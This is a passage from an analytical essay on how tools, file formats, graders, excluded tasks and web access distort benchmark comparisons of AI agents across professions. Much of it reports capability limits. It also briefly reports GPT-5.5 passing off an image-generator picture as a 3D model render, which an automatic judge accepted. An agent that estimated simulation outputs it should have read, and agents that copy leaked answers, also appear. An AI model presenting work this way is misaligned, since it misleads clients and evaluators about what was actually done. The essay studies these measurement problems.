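With 160 tasks per job, each score is uncertain by roughly five points either way. Law was GPT-5.2's weakest job and Gemini 3 Pro's strongest. Both models had the same tools, so the tools alone cannot explain why they rank the professions differently. Either the models differ in their legal and financial skills, or one of them copes better with these particular tools on one kind of task. (By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, Opus 4.6 had raised the best overall score to 30%.)

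Consulting was the weakest job for five of the six models. Clumsy file-editing tools are an unlikely cause. Only 58 of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a file, including 17% of the banking tasks and 7% of the consulting tasks. The three best agents scored between 4.9 and 7.2 points lower on these tasks than on the others. Even if editing tools caused the entire 7.2-point loss, they would lower the banking score by about 1.2 points and the consulting score by 0.5, so better tools would slightly widen banking's lead. File-reading tools could matter more, since every world requires agents to read files, but nobody has measured their effect. The all-or-nothing scoring is a simpler explanation, since a banking answer has to satisfy an average of 2.9 rubric statements and a consulting answer 4.7.

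### Software that agents leave closed

Agents' Last Exam usually provides the professional software. Sun and colleagues want each task to involve the program that experts in the field would use. Their virtual machines run Linux or Windows, with commercial packages such as Moldex3D, which simulates plastic flowing into a mold. Agents control the screen through 14 tools for actions such as clicking, typing, dragging and taking screenshots.

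Graphical software is listed as the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but in most combinations of model and scaffold, only a small share of the agent's actions involved the screen. Agents did the graphical tasks largely with scripts and typed commands. Wang and colleagues had already seen this preference for code in the Carnegie Mellon study that recorded people and agents doing the same work.

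Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) explains that the suite judges agents on the result and lets them choose the method, so they may work without professional software. A script is often the better method. An agent that fills in a workbook with Python does not need to open Excel, and it may make fewer mistakes than a person using a mouse. Low use of graphical software therefore does not prove that an agent is handicapped, and it matters mostly in work that depends on looking at something.

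Sun and colleagues describe several runs of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code in enough detail to see what went wrong. In a radiology task, two readers had drawn boxes around a suspected area of collapsed lung on each of nine chest X-rays. The agent had to inspect each image in a viewer called MicroDicom and choose the better box. Although the viewer was available throughout, the agent examined only a few images in detail and chose the other boxes using their coordinates and rules of thumb. It submitted all the required files but scored 0.33 out of 1.

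The agent did use the professional program, DaVinci Resolve, in a visual effects task that required it to cut a bird out of green-screen footage, place it over a sky and match a reference picture. It exported a video, but it had misunderstood what the reference picture called for and scored zero. Better access to Resolve would not have helped. In a third task, it worked through the Moldex3D setup screens correctly, then estimated some of the pressures and times it was supposed to read from the finished simulation.

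Giving an agent an extra tool can even lead it to use the wrong one. For an architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and deliver photorealistic pictures of it. Blender was available, but the Center for AI Safety found that the 3D model was crude and untextured, and that GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture with an image generator.

Unused software contributes to the elicitation gap if a modest change to the setup would get the agent to use it well. For the radiology task, one sentence in the prompt telling the agent to view every image might have been enough. If the agent had viewed all nine and still picked the wrong boxes, that would be evidence of weak competence. Sun and colleagues lean toward weak competence as the general explanation, arguing that agents improvise scripts because they lack specialist knowledge. But they also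 suspect that training gives models far more practice with tools in coding than in other professions, which could make a model default to scripting even where it knows the subject well.

Agents' habit of writing scripts instead of operating professional software may be weakening. An agent that can operate a program reliably has less reason to script around it. Sun and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026, and later models are fairly capable of using software with a mouse. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long workflows for computer-use agents, Snorkel AI lists Anthropic's Opus 5 at 44%.

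### Leaving out the screen or the licenses

Testers can also exclude the awkward software from the test. Agents' Last Exam has a command-line track, ALE-CLI, with 105 Linux tasks that an agent can attempt without seeing the screen, so scaffolds that cannot show a model images can also compete.

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.3% of the command-line tasks in ALE-CLI and 24.0% of the full public set, which implies that it passed about a quarter of the tasks outside ALE-CLI. If trouble with graphical software had been the main cause of its failures, it should have done clearly better on the command-line tasks. This comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks differ in subject and difficulty.

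The "unlicensed" track addresses cost by dropping every task that needs commercial design software, a paid online service or licensed data, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. A university group that can't afford Siemens NX can then run the same test as a large company, and no agent benefits from access to expensive programs.

Both tracks make conditions more equal by changing which work the test covers. Mechanical engineers and film editors are more likely than statisticians to depend on paid graphical software, so their fields will lose tasks first. If a suite has 20 tasks each in engineering and statistics, and 15 of the engineering tasks need a commercial program, the license-free version keeps five engineering tasks and perhaps all 20 in statistics. The remaining comparison is cleaner, but it covers only the part of engineering that people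 can do with free software. Such a track therefore measures an agent's breadth only across work that has good free tools.

The full suite still includes commercial software. Version 1.1, with 122 public tasks, covers animation in After Effects, 3D modeling in Siemens NX and scene building in Unreal Engine. Snorkel AI lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%, compared with 25% for the leader in June 2026. The tasks changed as well as the models, and most models ran in their own developer's scaffold, so this rise, like the one on the Remote Labor Index, does not measure model improvement alone.

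### Simulated tools

OccuBench, another suite that spans many occupations, needs no professional software because a language model simulates each profession's tools. When the agent calls a tool, for example to look up a shipment or change a pump's setting, that model writes a reply that the real system might have given. Testers can include any profession whose tools they can describe in words. They can therefore test agents on work that other suites can hardly cover, such as jobs that depend on a hospital's private records or a power plant's controls.

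Simulating professional software with a model equalizes access in one sense, since every profession gets tools that take and return text. But the quality of those tools depends on the model's knowledge of each profession. To imitate a shipping database, the model mostly has to invent plausible records and keep them consistent. To imitate a program for structural analysis, it would have to get the physics right. Otherwise it could give the agent credit for a beam that would break under its load, or penalize a sound design by reporting a fault that the real program would not find. Such errors will be more common in some professions than in others, and in the results they will look like differences in the agent's competence.

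Simulated software may also be too forgiving. A real program rejects a command with a misspelled option, but a language model simulating that program may run the command as if it were spelled correctly. This removes a difficulty that is part of the job in professions with strict, old-fashioned systems. When the simulator replies only in text, work that depends on looking at a drawing or listening to a recording either becomes easier or can't be tested.

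Testers can look for this bias by running the same agent with a different simulator. If the agent's best and worst professions change places, the original ranking partly reflected the simulator. Matching rankings are weaker evidence that the bias is absent, because two language models can make the same mistakes when simulating a design program. To rule that out, testers would have to run some tasks in the real software, at least for professions where they can get it.

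## File formats, graders and excluded work

An agent with the right program can still fail a project because of a file problem. It has to read the client's files, save its work in a form the client can use, and deliver files that open properly on the grader's computer. Spreadsheets and PDFs rarely cause trouble, because free software reads and writes them well. A layered Photoshop image or a building drawing in Autodesk's DWG format can fail at any of these steps. Poor file support therefore tends to hurt agents more on design and engineering projects than on accounting projects.

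The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) describes a GDPval task in which a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable-winding system from technical specifications and delivers a 3D model and a PowerPoint presentation. An agent might misread the specifications, build a sound model but export it badly, or submit good files that a grader without design software cannot inspect. Any of these could change its score in mechanical engineering but would be weak evidence of its skill at designing test benches.

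### Reading the client's files

About two thirds of GDPval's tasks come with at least one reference file, and some with as many as 38. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone how often agents misread these files, because a misread file and a bad decision both produce a losing deliverable.

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests file handling more directly. It simulates the workspaces of five workers, including a logistics manager and a software developer, which together hold 20,476 files of 74 types. In each of 388 tasks, the agent must find the relevant files and combine their contents. Agents met 43.3% of the grading criteria on average, and the best combination of model and scaffold met about 60%, while people working with AI tools met 80.7%. In every setup, agents were weakest at understanding mixed file types and working out which earlier version each file came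 from.

Missing tools may cause some of these failures. If a scaffold has no converter for an old file format, even a very good model cannot read the file. But if a model receives both tables as clean text and overlooks the link between them, the problem is the model's competence. Tang and colleagues do not separate these causes, but their results suggest that a suite with few file types will overstate performance in professions that use many. Tang and colleagues count fewer than ten file types in GDPval.

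GDPval's instructions also make reading easier. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where in a reference file to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions because it struggled to work out the missing context. Its normal score therefore depends partly on the task writer's directions, which probably help most in professions where tasks come with many files.

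### Win rates by format

Patwardhan and colleagues also broke down their 2025 results by the type of file the agent delivered, and The Decoder gives the figures from their chart. Claude Opus 4.1's win rate against professionals was 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs, 48% on PowerPoint presentations and 50% on all other formats. GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text, 36% on Excel files and 49% on other formats.

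If trouble with files were the main obstacle, the results should have been reversed, with agents doing best on plain text, which needs no special software. PDFs, Excel files and the "other" group make up more than 80% of the deliverables, which leaves fewer than 44 of the 220 public tasks for text and PowerPoint together. The text scores are therefore rough, but a difference of more than 30 points for Claude is unlikely to be mostly chance.

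The Decoder suspects that neat layout sways graders and can mask weak content in a way that plain text can't. The most attractive files don't always have the best content. On AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most attractive files of any model but met only 42% of the content criteria, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5. That doesn't show that attractive files swayed GDPval's graders, who are experienced professionals, in 2025. Layout is also part of the job when a client asks for a presentation.

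Another explanation is that the text tasks involve different work. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the occupations and task types that involve text tend to differ from those that involve other formats. If editors mostly hand in text and real estate agents mostly hand in PDFs, a low score on text could mean that AI agents write badly or that it is hard to edit as well as an experienced editor. Likewise, a high score for real estate agents might partly reflect how well AI agents produce PDFs. To separate the effects of format and profession, testers would have to vary the format within a profession, for example by asking for the same market analysis as plain text and as a PDF. The public tasks do not allow this because there are only five per occupation.

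Claude's lead over GPT-5 on spreadsheets and presentations may come partly from the file-creation feature of its web interface.

GDPval scores have since risen a great deal. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 on the same measure, which appears to be the latest published score. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead reported results on GDPval-AA v2, a variant that gives each model a chess-style Elo rating rather than a share of tasks. EconoTimes (2026) noted in October that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score.

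The 84.9% is a single total, so plain text could still lag. If text made up a tenth of the tasks and GPT-5.5 still won only 22% of those, it would need about 92% on everything else to reach that total, which is possible. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that larger gains on GDPval accompany faster growth in business use of the company's most capable models, which is some evidence that the scores track something customers value. Better file handling could partly explain this link, since it would raise scores and also make a product more useful in an office.

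### Making the file

For the cable-winding task, an agent without design software would have to write out the geometry of a 3D file by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues avoided this by adding software packages to the environment of OpenAI's models and listing them in the prompt. One is CadQuery, a Python library for building solid objects from code. An agent can use it to specify a plate's dimensions, cut holes in the plate and export the result in a format that engineering programs can open. For audio, they added Pedalboard, which applies studio effects such as compression and reverb, and pyloudnorm, which measures how loud a recording sounds to a listener. Other additions handle video and subtitles, and the environment already had well over a hundred packages for jobs like editing spreadsheets, analyzing sound and drawing charts.

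These packages suit agents well because they take written commands, but they support some professions better than others. An audio technician's agent can set a podcast to the right loudness by reading a number, but it cannot hear whether a cut sounds abrupt. CadQuery covers much of what a mechanical engineer does with machined parts, but it lacks the ready-made walls, doors and schedules that an architect would have in a building-design program.

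A single tool can raise scores a lot in design work. OpenAI tested models on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, with and without a Python tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.6% without the tool and 83.4% with it, and GPT-5.5 rose from 44.4% to 55.8%. Three models from other companies gained about 25 points each. GPT-5.5 beat all three without Python but lost to two of them with it. Rescaling all the scores in the same way would not change the models' order, so this reversal is good evidence that missing tools hurt some models more than others. A suite without a code tool could also understate engineering scores by about 11 to 27 points, if its engineering tasks resembled this test.

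### Checking the file

An agent with the right packages may still not check what it has made. GPT-5 lost to professionals mainly because of formatting errors, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a more demanding prompt. The prompt told the agent to create PDFs with LibreOffice, use fonts available on all common systems and avoid unusual characters, including a special hyphen that some computers display badly. Before submitting, the agent had to convert each page or slide to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, fix any problems and repeat the checks. The researchers also let the agent fetch material from the web, and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

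Over half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained black squares, which disappeared with the new prompt. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of agents that visually inspected their deliverables rose from 15% to 97%. Patwardhan and colleagues credit the prompt with raising the win rate by 5 percentage points.

Most of this improvement came from closing an elicitation gap. GPT-5 could already turn a page into an image and look at it, but it rarely did so until the prompt explicitly told it to. The remaining PowerPoint errors are harder to explain this way. Nearly all the agents now inspected their files, yet almost two thirds of the presentations still had serious faults, which the agents either failed to notice or could not repair. Weak competence is probably part of the reason, although a better program for making slides might also have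 helped.

The 5 points are an average over all the occupations, and the benefit must have been uneven. Professions that deliver formatted pages and slides had the most to gain. One of GDPval's retail experts, for example, described tasks that included revenue forecasts and presentations for executives. A customer service representative who writes a plain reply has no pages to check. Film editors probably fall in between, because the prompt told the agent to extract still images from a video and look for corruption. That would catch a black frame but not a soundtrack that runs late. The prompt had no step for listening to audio or for rotating a 3D model to look for faults.

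If half of the tasks ended in a PDF or a presentation and the prompt helped only with those, an average gain of 5 points would mean 10 points for a profession that delivers only those files and none for a profession that delivers only text. One paragraph about fonts and page images could therefore change the gap between the two professions by 10 points, even with the same model.

### Which failures are faults of equipment

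Mazeika and colleagues went through the reasons that evaluators wrote down in about 400 evaluations on the Remote Labor Index and sorted the agents' deliverables by what was wrong with them. One deliverable can have several problems, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Each problem could have come from the setup or from the agent:

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Possible fault in the equipment | Possible fault in the agent |
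|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% | No program that exports the format properly | Did not open the finished file |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Time limit too short | Stopped early or overlooked part of the brief |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Robotic speech generator, weak drawing program | Poor visual judgment |
| Inconsistent files | 14.8% | Image generator that redraws the object each time | Used the generator instead of building one 3D model |

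Corrupted and unusable files look most like equipment faults, though some of the 17.6% must come from carelessness. One of the architecture projects asks for furniture layouts in a single DWG file, and FreeCAD, a free design program, can write that format only with a separate converter. An agent without the converter would fail to deliver a usable drawing however well it had arranged the furniture. But the testers gave agents a list of the formats that graders could open, and an agent that can type commands can at least check that a file is not empty.

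Inconsistency more clearly has mixed causes. An image generator draws every view afresh, so we would expect a house to change its appearance from one picture to the next. A single 3D model would have kept the views consistent. In the command-line setup, the testers urged agents in the prompt to use the generators, so they are partly to blame for a poor choice of tool.

Mazeika and colleagues worked from evaluators' comments, which describe the flaws in finished files. Logs of each agent's actions would be more useful for finding the causes. For example, they could show whether an agent tried to export a drawing and got an error or never tried.

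Repairing every corrupted file would not raise the automation rate by 17.6 points. The other three categories add up to 96.1%, so if every deliverable had at least one problem, as few as 3.9% might have had corruption alone. Even those would not all succeed after repair, because evaluators could not check the design of files that did not open.

GDPval's results are similarly ambiguous. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver files they had promised, or used the wrong format. The paper describes file tools for OpenAI's models and Claude, but nothing comparable for Gemini and Grok. If those two had no good way to create files, the setup caused some of the missing files.

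### Opening files for grading

Human experts did the grading for GDPval's main results, but hiring them is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also offers an automatic grader, a version of GPT-5 that opens the files and compares the agent's work with the professional's. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The automatic grader also has limited tools. It has no internet access, can run only Python code, has limited ability to transcribe speech and handles other sounds poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 public tasks (5.5%) as ungradable for such reasons. Three of the 12 are software development tasks that need other languages, which leaves only two of that occupation's five public tasks. An outsider who uses this grader to compare professions will therefore have almost no evidence about software development,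 where agents are generally strongest.

Missing fonts can also bias the comparison. The grader has substitutes for common fonts, but some professionals used others, so their files may not look as they intended. An agent that has learned to use only standard fonts avoids this problem, so the error will usually favor the agent. It will affect graphic work more than bookkeeping.

One replication suggests how much the grader and setup can matter together. Contributors to Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, rebuilt the public part of the suite by Patwardhan and colleagues and ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. The automatic grader gave it 47.3% (±6.2 points), while OpenAI's official leaderboard listed 34.6%. The rebuilt version also replaced the code interpreter with other tools and left out two packages that would not install, though these probably made little difference because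 they only connect to commercial databases. Either the automatic grader was too generous or the new tools suited GPT-5 better, and one run is not enough to determine which.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) relies on human evaluators, who view the files in a web browser. The viewer handles dozens of formats, including many 3D and CAD files, but only partly supports complex layer effects in Photoshop files. A designer's elaborate layered file may therefore look worse in the viewer than in Photoshop, while an agent's flat image is unaffected. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but they all used the same viewer, so their agreement doesn't rule out display errors.

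Viewing is a bigger problem when the judge is an AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that was supposed to open both deliverables in real applications and inspect them as a client would. The center tuned it on four earlier agents by setting a single threshold so that its overall pass rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge | Overestimate |
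|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3 times |

The center's explanation is that judging such work takes the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the 3D project and examine the crude model inside to discover that GPT-5.5 made its attractive bathroom picture with an image generator. A judge that cannot reliably operate the software sees only the picture. This also explains why the error appeared with newer AI models, whose pictures are good enough to hide a bad 3D model. The tuning does not seem to be at fault, because the overestimate stayed at roughly two and a half to three times when the center tried other reasonable thresholds.

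The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), so it may be good enough to compare models. Comparing professions is riskier, because how often the judge misses faults probably depends on the software. It can read a spreadsheet's formulas directly, but has to rotate and zoom to find a fault in a building model. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 10% of projects in both data analysis and architecture. A judge that reads data files correctly but accepts too many attractive renderings might report 10% and 30%, which would make architecture look like the agent's stronger field.

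An agent with weak tools usually looks worse than it is, while weak tools for the judge can make the agent look better than it is. In architecture the two errors could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

### Work that never enters the test

If testers cannot supply the software for a task or open the resulting file, they often drop the task. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people. Mazeika and colleagues converted some files that their viewer could not display, for example turning Adobe Illustrator drawings into layered PDFs, and dropped projects whose files they could not convert.

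These decisions are sensible for a test that other people can repeat. But as with the license-free track of Agents' Last Exam, they limit which work is tested, so "mechanical engineers" in GDPval represents only the part of the job that needs no proprietary software, however small that part is.

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Let $w$ be the share of a profession's work that the suite can include, $p$ the agent's success rate on that work, and $q$ its success rate on the rest. The suite reports $p$, but the success rate over the whole job is $wp + (1-w)q$. The reported score is therefore too high by

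$$p - \left[wp + (1-w)q\right] = (1-w)(p-q).$$

In an invented example, the agent succeeds on 60% of the included work and 10% of the excluded work in both accounting and mechanical engineering. The suite can include 90% of accounting but only 40% of engineering:

| | Included share | Reported score | Score over the whole job | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 90% | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
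| Mechanical engineering | 40% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The agent scores the same in both professions on the suite, but its scores over the whole job differ by 25 points. If a profession counts toward breadth when the agent succeeds on at least half of its work, both would count based on the suite's results, although the agent meets that standard in only one. If many professions are like engineering, the measured breadth could be far too large.

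The error depends on $q$ being lower than $p$, which is plausible for GDPval. An agent that lacks a proprietary program cannot do the work that depends on it, so $q$ is close to zero for today's product. With adequate tools, the model's $q$ might be much higher. Some proprietary programs take written commands, which would suit an agent, and a model that does well with free engineering software may do equally well with commercial software. Selection would then cause little error, but we cannot confirm this using a suite without those programs.

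The Remote Labor Index dropped projects in awkward proprietary formats, which probably removed work that agents do badly. But Mazeika and colleagues also excluded back-end programming and desktop applications because evaluators could not easily judge them in a web browser, and agents are good at programming. They excluded content writing and related categories too, because AI could already do many of those projects. The latter two exclusions lower the automation rate compared with a random sample of freelance work, so excluding work does not always make an agent look better than it is.

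Counting categories has a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues considered 43 of Upwork's 64 categories suitable (their appendix says 45), and the finished suite has projects from 23. An agent that met some standard in all 23 would have met it in 36% of Upwork's categories, which would be little evidence about the rest. Reporting that it could do "every kind of freelance work tested" would be true but misleading.

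Test builders could reduce the problem by publishing how many tasks they rejected in each profession and why. Mazeika and colleagues list their criteria and the categories they ruled out from the start, but they don't report how many of the 550 projects they collected were rejected under each criterion. With those counts, a reader could roughly estimate $w$ for architecture or video and see where the reported score covers only a small part of the work.

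## Web access and specialist reference sources

A bookkeeper reconciling a month's accounts usually has everything needed in the client's folder, so an AI agent doing that job loses almost nothing without web access. A purchasing agent comparing forklift prices has to find them on suppliers' websites, and a journalist covering this morning's court ruling has even less material to start with. Without web access, these two tasks may become impossible.

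*Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls this difference *work openness*. In closed work, the agent has the relevant information and rules before it starts, while in open work it has to discover them along the way. Openness also varies within a single suite. In one GDPval task, the agent writes a report on an insurance claim and is given two field investigators' reports. In another, it answers a question about a federal retirement savings plan and has to look up the rules online.

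The effect of losing web access on a comparison depends on what share of each profession's tasks need outside sources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a journalist's tasks and 10% of a bookkeeper's need the web, and that losing it lowers the success rate on those tasks by 30 points. The journalist's score then falls by 27 points and the bookkeeper's by 3, which shifts the comparison by 24 points in the bookkeeper's favor.

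### The suites' rules

Unlike GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents does not allow browsing. Vidgen and colleagues turned off web search so that others could repeat the test, and they put every file a task requires into its simulated workplace. If the files are complete, the ban puts no profession at a disadvantage. But it changes the work, because a lawyer who is given the relevant statutes no longer has to find them.

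Permission to browse does not guarantee equal access. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models and Claude in different setups. Brand and Burnham point out that the paper gives no details about the setup for Gemini and Grok. A model with a poor search tool will look worst in the professions that need the most research.

Search can also lower scores. *$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with and without web search on expert tasks in law, finance, healthcare, industry and natural science. A model passed a task if it earned at least 70% of the available points. On the 200 tasks written for an international audience, search raised the pass rate of 11 models, lowered it for five and left one unchanged. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, while Hunyuan 2.0 fell from 8.5% to 3.0%.

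The benefit of web search differed by field. In natural science it helped only a little, probably because the questions required analysis more than facts. In healthcare it sometimes supplied a missing clinical detail, but on one question it led models toward American or European cancer guidelines when the task required Chinese ones. Results also depended on the search tool: Claude Opus 4.6 did best with Anthropic's own search setup, worse with no search, and worst with search through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models.

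*CaseFacts* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model that checked claims against US Supreme Court decisions. The prompt already listed the cases the model could cite. Adding web search slightly lowered its scores, partly because the search turned up cases that were not on the list. So giving every agent web access may help the journalist's agent but slightly hurt the bookkeeper's.

### Tests that change with age

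Brand and Burnham, who reviewed GDPval for the research group Epoch AI, classify more than half of its tasks as research-based. They tested every link in the 220 public tasks and found dead links in two. They estimate that about 5% of tasks were written from a perspective that later events have made outdated.

A dead link lowers the agent's score unless the agent finds a saved copy elsewhere, because the professional had the source and the agent does not. The two tasks with dead links are less than 1% of the public set, but each is one of only five public tasks for its occupation. If an agent would have won three of those five and loses one because of a dead link, its score for that occupation falls from 60% to 40%. More than two tasks could be affected, since a link can still open after the page has lost the information.

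Hindsight usually helps the agent. One GDPval task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still to come. The professional had to forecast, but an agent tested in 2026 can look up what happened. If hindsight raises the chance of winning such a task from 50% to 80%, it adds 1.5 points to the total score when 5% of tasks are affected, and 6 points in an occupation where one task in five calls for a forecast. Hindsight is likely to raise agents' scores more in market analysis and planning than in work that involves summarizing a fixed set of documents.

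A later test date can also lower scores. If a tax threshold has changed since the professional wrote the reference answer, an agent that finds the current figure may be marked wrong. Switching off the web only partly solves this, because a newer model may have learned about later events in training. Two models tested a year apart have therefore done slightly different tasks, and the difference is largest in professions whose facts change quickly.

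A test builder can reduce the problem by telling the agent to answer as of a stated date, as *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does for questions on which the law may change. The date makes clear which answer is correct, but a search may still return later rulings, which the agent has to ignore.

### Paid and private sources

The open web holds only part of what professionals consult. Lawyers search case-law databases, financial analysts read prices from market data terminals, and nurses work from patient records. An agent with a browser but no login may be well equipped for a journalist's work but lack the records a nurse needs.

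Several recent tests give agents specialist reference sources as well as web access. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) provides Google Search and a search tool for EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. Drozdov and colleagues connect agents to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) has 50 healthcare and 80 finance tasks. Agents have no web access and receive the private material as files. In one healthcare task, an urgent-care clinician wants to discharge a patient with apparent Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. The patient's chart records neck pain and slurred speech, which should make the agent consider a torn artery. In a finance task, screenshots from a Bloomberg terminal show a share price in South African cents, but somebody entered it as rand. The error makes a holding worth about $260,000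 appear to be worth $26 million.

These files give the agent the evidence a professional would use, without a hospital login or a terminal subscription. The agent also doesn't have to query the record system or terminal, so the scores are little evidence of how well it could do so. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. Missing data probably explains few of the failures, because reviewers checked that the files were sufficient.

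Testers can measure how much a source helps by running the same model with and without it. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) asked for 500 specific figures from company reports, first with web search alone and then with a structured financial database as well. Drozdov and colleagues compared a full set of research tools with no tools on 413 questions about US law. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced web search with specialist tools in several fields.

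| Experiment | Model | Without the specialist source | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company figures: database added to web search (Kim and Huang) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| Legal research: web, case law and other tools added (Drozdov and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% |
| Medicine and biology: specialist tools in place of web search (Du and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 53.1% | 43.4% |
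| | GLM-4.5 | 27.7% | 34.9% |
| Video: specialist tools in place of web search (Du and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 36.0% | 46.0% |

The financial experiment is the cleanest of the three because the database was the main thing that changed. The three models' scores were up to 51 points apart with web search alone, but with the database they were within 2 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error. A reader who saw only the web search scores would conclude that Claude was far worse at financial research, even though most of the gap disappears with the database.

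Claude's 71-point gain overstates how much the database helps in general. Claude's search tool returned only short extracts, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini could open whole pages and read tables in PDFs. In 55% of cases, Claude also found relevant information but never committed to an answer, which Kim and Huang estimate accounts for about 35 points of the gap. The gains of 18 and 21 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini are a better guide, but they are probably still too high for financial work as a whole, since analysts do much more than look up figures. Kim and Huang also drew the questions from the database, so it was certain to contain every answer, and they work for Daloopa, the company that sells it.

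The legal result measures the combined effect of all the tools, because nobody ran the models with web search but without CourtListener. Part of the drop comes from strict scoring. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its cited web addresses are valid, which is hard to do from memory. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell only from 85.4% to 63.0%.

Drozdov and colleagues note that the strongest models lost the most without tools, and infer that these models' advantage comes from finding and reading legal sources. This inference is weaker when the losses are measured in log-odds. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 34 points and GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest model, lost about 10, but their losses in log-odds were nearly equal, at 2.1 and 1.9. Both losses are large compared with the effects in the scaffold experiments described earlier, so a test suite that withholds research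 tools from agents doing legal work could lower their scores far more than a poorly designed scaffold would.

Specialist tools helped much less in the third experiment. GPT-5 gained 10 points in video and 7 in maps but lost about 10 in both medicine and finance, and its overall score barely changed. This is surprising because Du and colleagues built most of the questions from the specialist tools' output and removed those that web search alone could answer. The models often chose the wrong tool or called it incorrectly, and finance had the most tools to choose from. With about 100 questions per field, some of these changes could be due to chance, and models have improved at using tools since 2025. Still, a licensed database does not close an elicitation gap if the agent can't use the database, and replacing web access with a database may create another gap.

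None of these experiments removes a patient's record, but the result would be easy to predict, because an agent cannot find a particular patient's blood results on the web the way it can reconstruct some company figures from public filings. Testers therefore have to supply the record, as Finley and colleagues do, or leave the task out, as GDPval does by excluding work that needs personal data.

### When browsing reveals the answer

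Web access can also raise an agent's score by letting it find existing answers. If a freelancer has posted a finished animation in an online portfolio, an agent asked to make the same animation might find and copy it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts such leaks into three levels. At the mildest level, search results include links that name the test or the question, which can steer the agent toward material about the test. At the second, the leak reveals the question's context, which narrows the search. At the worst, a page contains the answer, and the agent only has to copy it.

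Leaks are probably uneven across professions. Designers, film editors and journalists often publish their work, while bookkeepers and nurses almost never do. Browsing could therefore inflate design scores without affecting bookkeeping scores, the opposite of the error caused by missing web access. Brand and Burnham expect the overall effect on the Remote Labor Index to be small, because most of its projects are private and few seem to depend on specific information online.

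A correct final answer does not show how the agent got it. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial search with 123 tasks, also grades the evidence behind each answer. In 17.5% of attempts with a correct answer, the agent had no complete, verifiable chain of evidence. The reason might be memory, a lucky guess, careless note-taking or a leak, but a test that checks only the answer would count all of these attempts as successful research.

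The usual defense is a *blocklist* of sites the agent may not open, like the one for the Remote Labor Index. Blocklists miss copies of the same material on archives and other sites. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that a published blocklist meant to keep test questions out of training data covered only 1.5% of the contaminated cases. Blocking every listed site completely would have covered 21%. Those figures concern training rather than browsing, but copies spread in the same way.

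Blocking whole sites also blocks legitimate sources. One Remote Labor Index project requires a new arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" and links to the song on YouTube. If the testers blocked YouTube to hide a freelancer's finished arrangement, the agent could not hear the original.

### A fair rule and its costs

A fair rule for comparing professions would give each agent the sources that a competent professional would use for the task, as they stood when the professional did it. A bookkeeping agent might need only the client's folder. A journalism agent would get a searchable archive of the web up to the date of the assignment, without any copies of the finished article, and a legal agent would get a case-law database with the same kind of cutoff. This rule applies the standard of adequate tools to information, so access would differ between professions, but the elicitation gaps should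 be similarly small.

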